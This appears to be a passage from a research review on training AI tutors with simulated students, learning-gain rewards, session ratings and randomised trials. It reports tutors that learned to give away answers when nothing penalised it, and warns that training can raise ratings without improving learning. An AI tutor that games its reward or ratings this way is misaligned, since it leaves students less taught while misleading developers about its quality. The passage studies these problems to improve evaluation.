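Giving away the answer no longer helped the student on the test, but the checks were still necessary. A 4-billion-parameter tutor trained without them handed over the solution in 61% of sessions, while one trained with them did so in 31%. The gains were almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. Handing over the answer carried no penalty without the checks, so nothing in training discouraged the habit. The researchers trained each version only once, so the exact difference is uncertain.

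The gain was also a poor way to tell tutors apart. The competent tutors had gains between 0.19 and 0.29, but two that gave away the answer in 83% and 93% of sessions still had gains of 0.13 and 0.14. Much of the improvement seems to have come from the student's own attempts.

Macina and colleagues found that their largest tutor had learned to ask students to justify their answers more often, with these requests rising from 9.0% to 21.8% of its moves. Encouragement stayed rare, rising only from 1.7% to 2.0%. The tutor also stopped setting work for the student to do alone. Such work might help over several problems, but it brought no reward in a session about one.

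A real student can get discouraged and quit, but the student model can't, so encouragement is unlikely to raise its score. A session rating could supply what the learning test leaves out. Preferably, the tutor would only have to reach a minimum rating, so that it has to keep the student willing to continue but gains nothing from further praise. Macina and colleagues did not test this, though they suggest adding other objectives to the reward.

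### Simulated students who make real mistakes

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, tried to make simulated students more realistic by training them on records of real chess players, English learners and maths students. Most students had few records, so the researchers first trained a model on many students in a subject and then adapted a copy to each individual. In chess, these copies predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 45% for Maia2, a model built to predict human moves, and 23% for GPT-5.4 when asked to imitate the player.

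The simulated students also had to respond to teaching. After reading an explanation of a mistake, the chess simulators switched to the recommended move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. The researchers count a higher figure as better, but real players often misunderstand or ignore advice. In chess and maths, a language model wrote the explanations, and the target was the correct answer rather than what a real student did next. The simulators make realistic mistakes, but they may therefore learn too easily, much as Qin and colleagues' simulated clients gave in too easily.

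Yang and colleagues then used the version trained on many players to train a chess tutor. The tutor's reward depended on how much the simulated student's move improved, as judged by a chess engine, and was reduced if the tutor misdescribed the board or departed from the intended teaching style. Eight competitive players rated the result without knowing which tutor was which.

| Tutor | Replies without a misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
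|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor did best on every measure, but the realistic student may not be the only reason. Only the StudentSim reward included the checks on accuracy and teaching style, and the tutor's lead was much larger on those two measures than on the quality of guidance. Adding similar checks to the GPT-5.4 reward would have made the comparison fairer. The players rated the tutor's advice without learning from it, so their scores are expert ratings and not evidence that anyone's chess improved.

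### Checking ratings against trials

Developers can test whether a rating reflects learning by collecting it in a randomised trial that also measures learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) did this with 7,200 students over three semesters. University instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. The tools improved results in supervised, in-person exams but did not change students' course evaluations. A developer who had only the evaluations would have missed the improvement. However, the evaluations covered whole courses, and ratings of the AI tools themselves might have reflected it.

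Ratings can also favour a tool that doesn't help more. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests* (2026), participants testing software found general-purpose AI more helpful than a tool that only recommended what to test, but they didn't cover the requirements significantly more thoroughly with it. Success during practice can mislead too. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 839 Turkish high school students. Those with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower in an exam without help. Students whose GPT-4 was instructed to act as a tutor scored about the same as those without AI.

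To calibrate a session rating, a developer could randomly assign students to several versions of a tutor and test them some weeks later. Suppose version A averages a rating of 3.8 out of 5 and an exam score of 61%, while version B averages 4.2 and 67%. Based on only these two versions, one rating point seems to correspond to 15 percentage points on the exam. If the developer then trains version C on ratings and it averages 4.6, we would expect an average exam score of 73%. An actual score of 62% would show that training had raised ratings without students learning more. The developer needs a new trial after training because the old calibration may no longer hold.

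Expert ratings also need to be checked against outcomes. *StudentBench* (2026) measured students' learning with AI tutors, human tutors and no tutor, and separately collected 2,028 comparisons of AI lesson plans from 51 expert tutors. Data like these can show whether students learn more from the AI tutors whose plans experts prefer. A counselling trial would need to be longer, since it would take months to learn whether clients like Ruth were better off.
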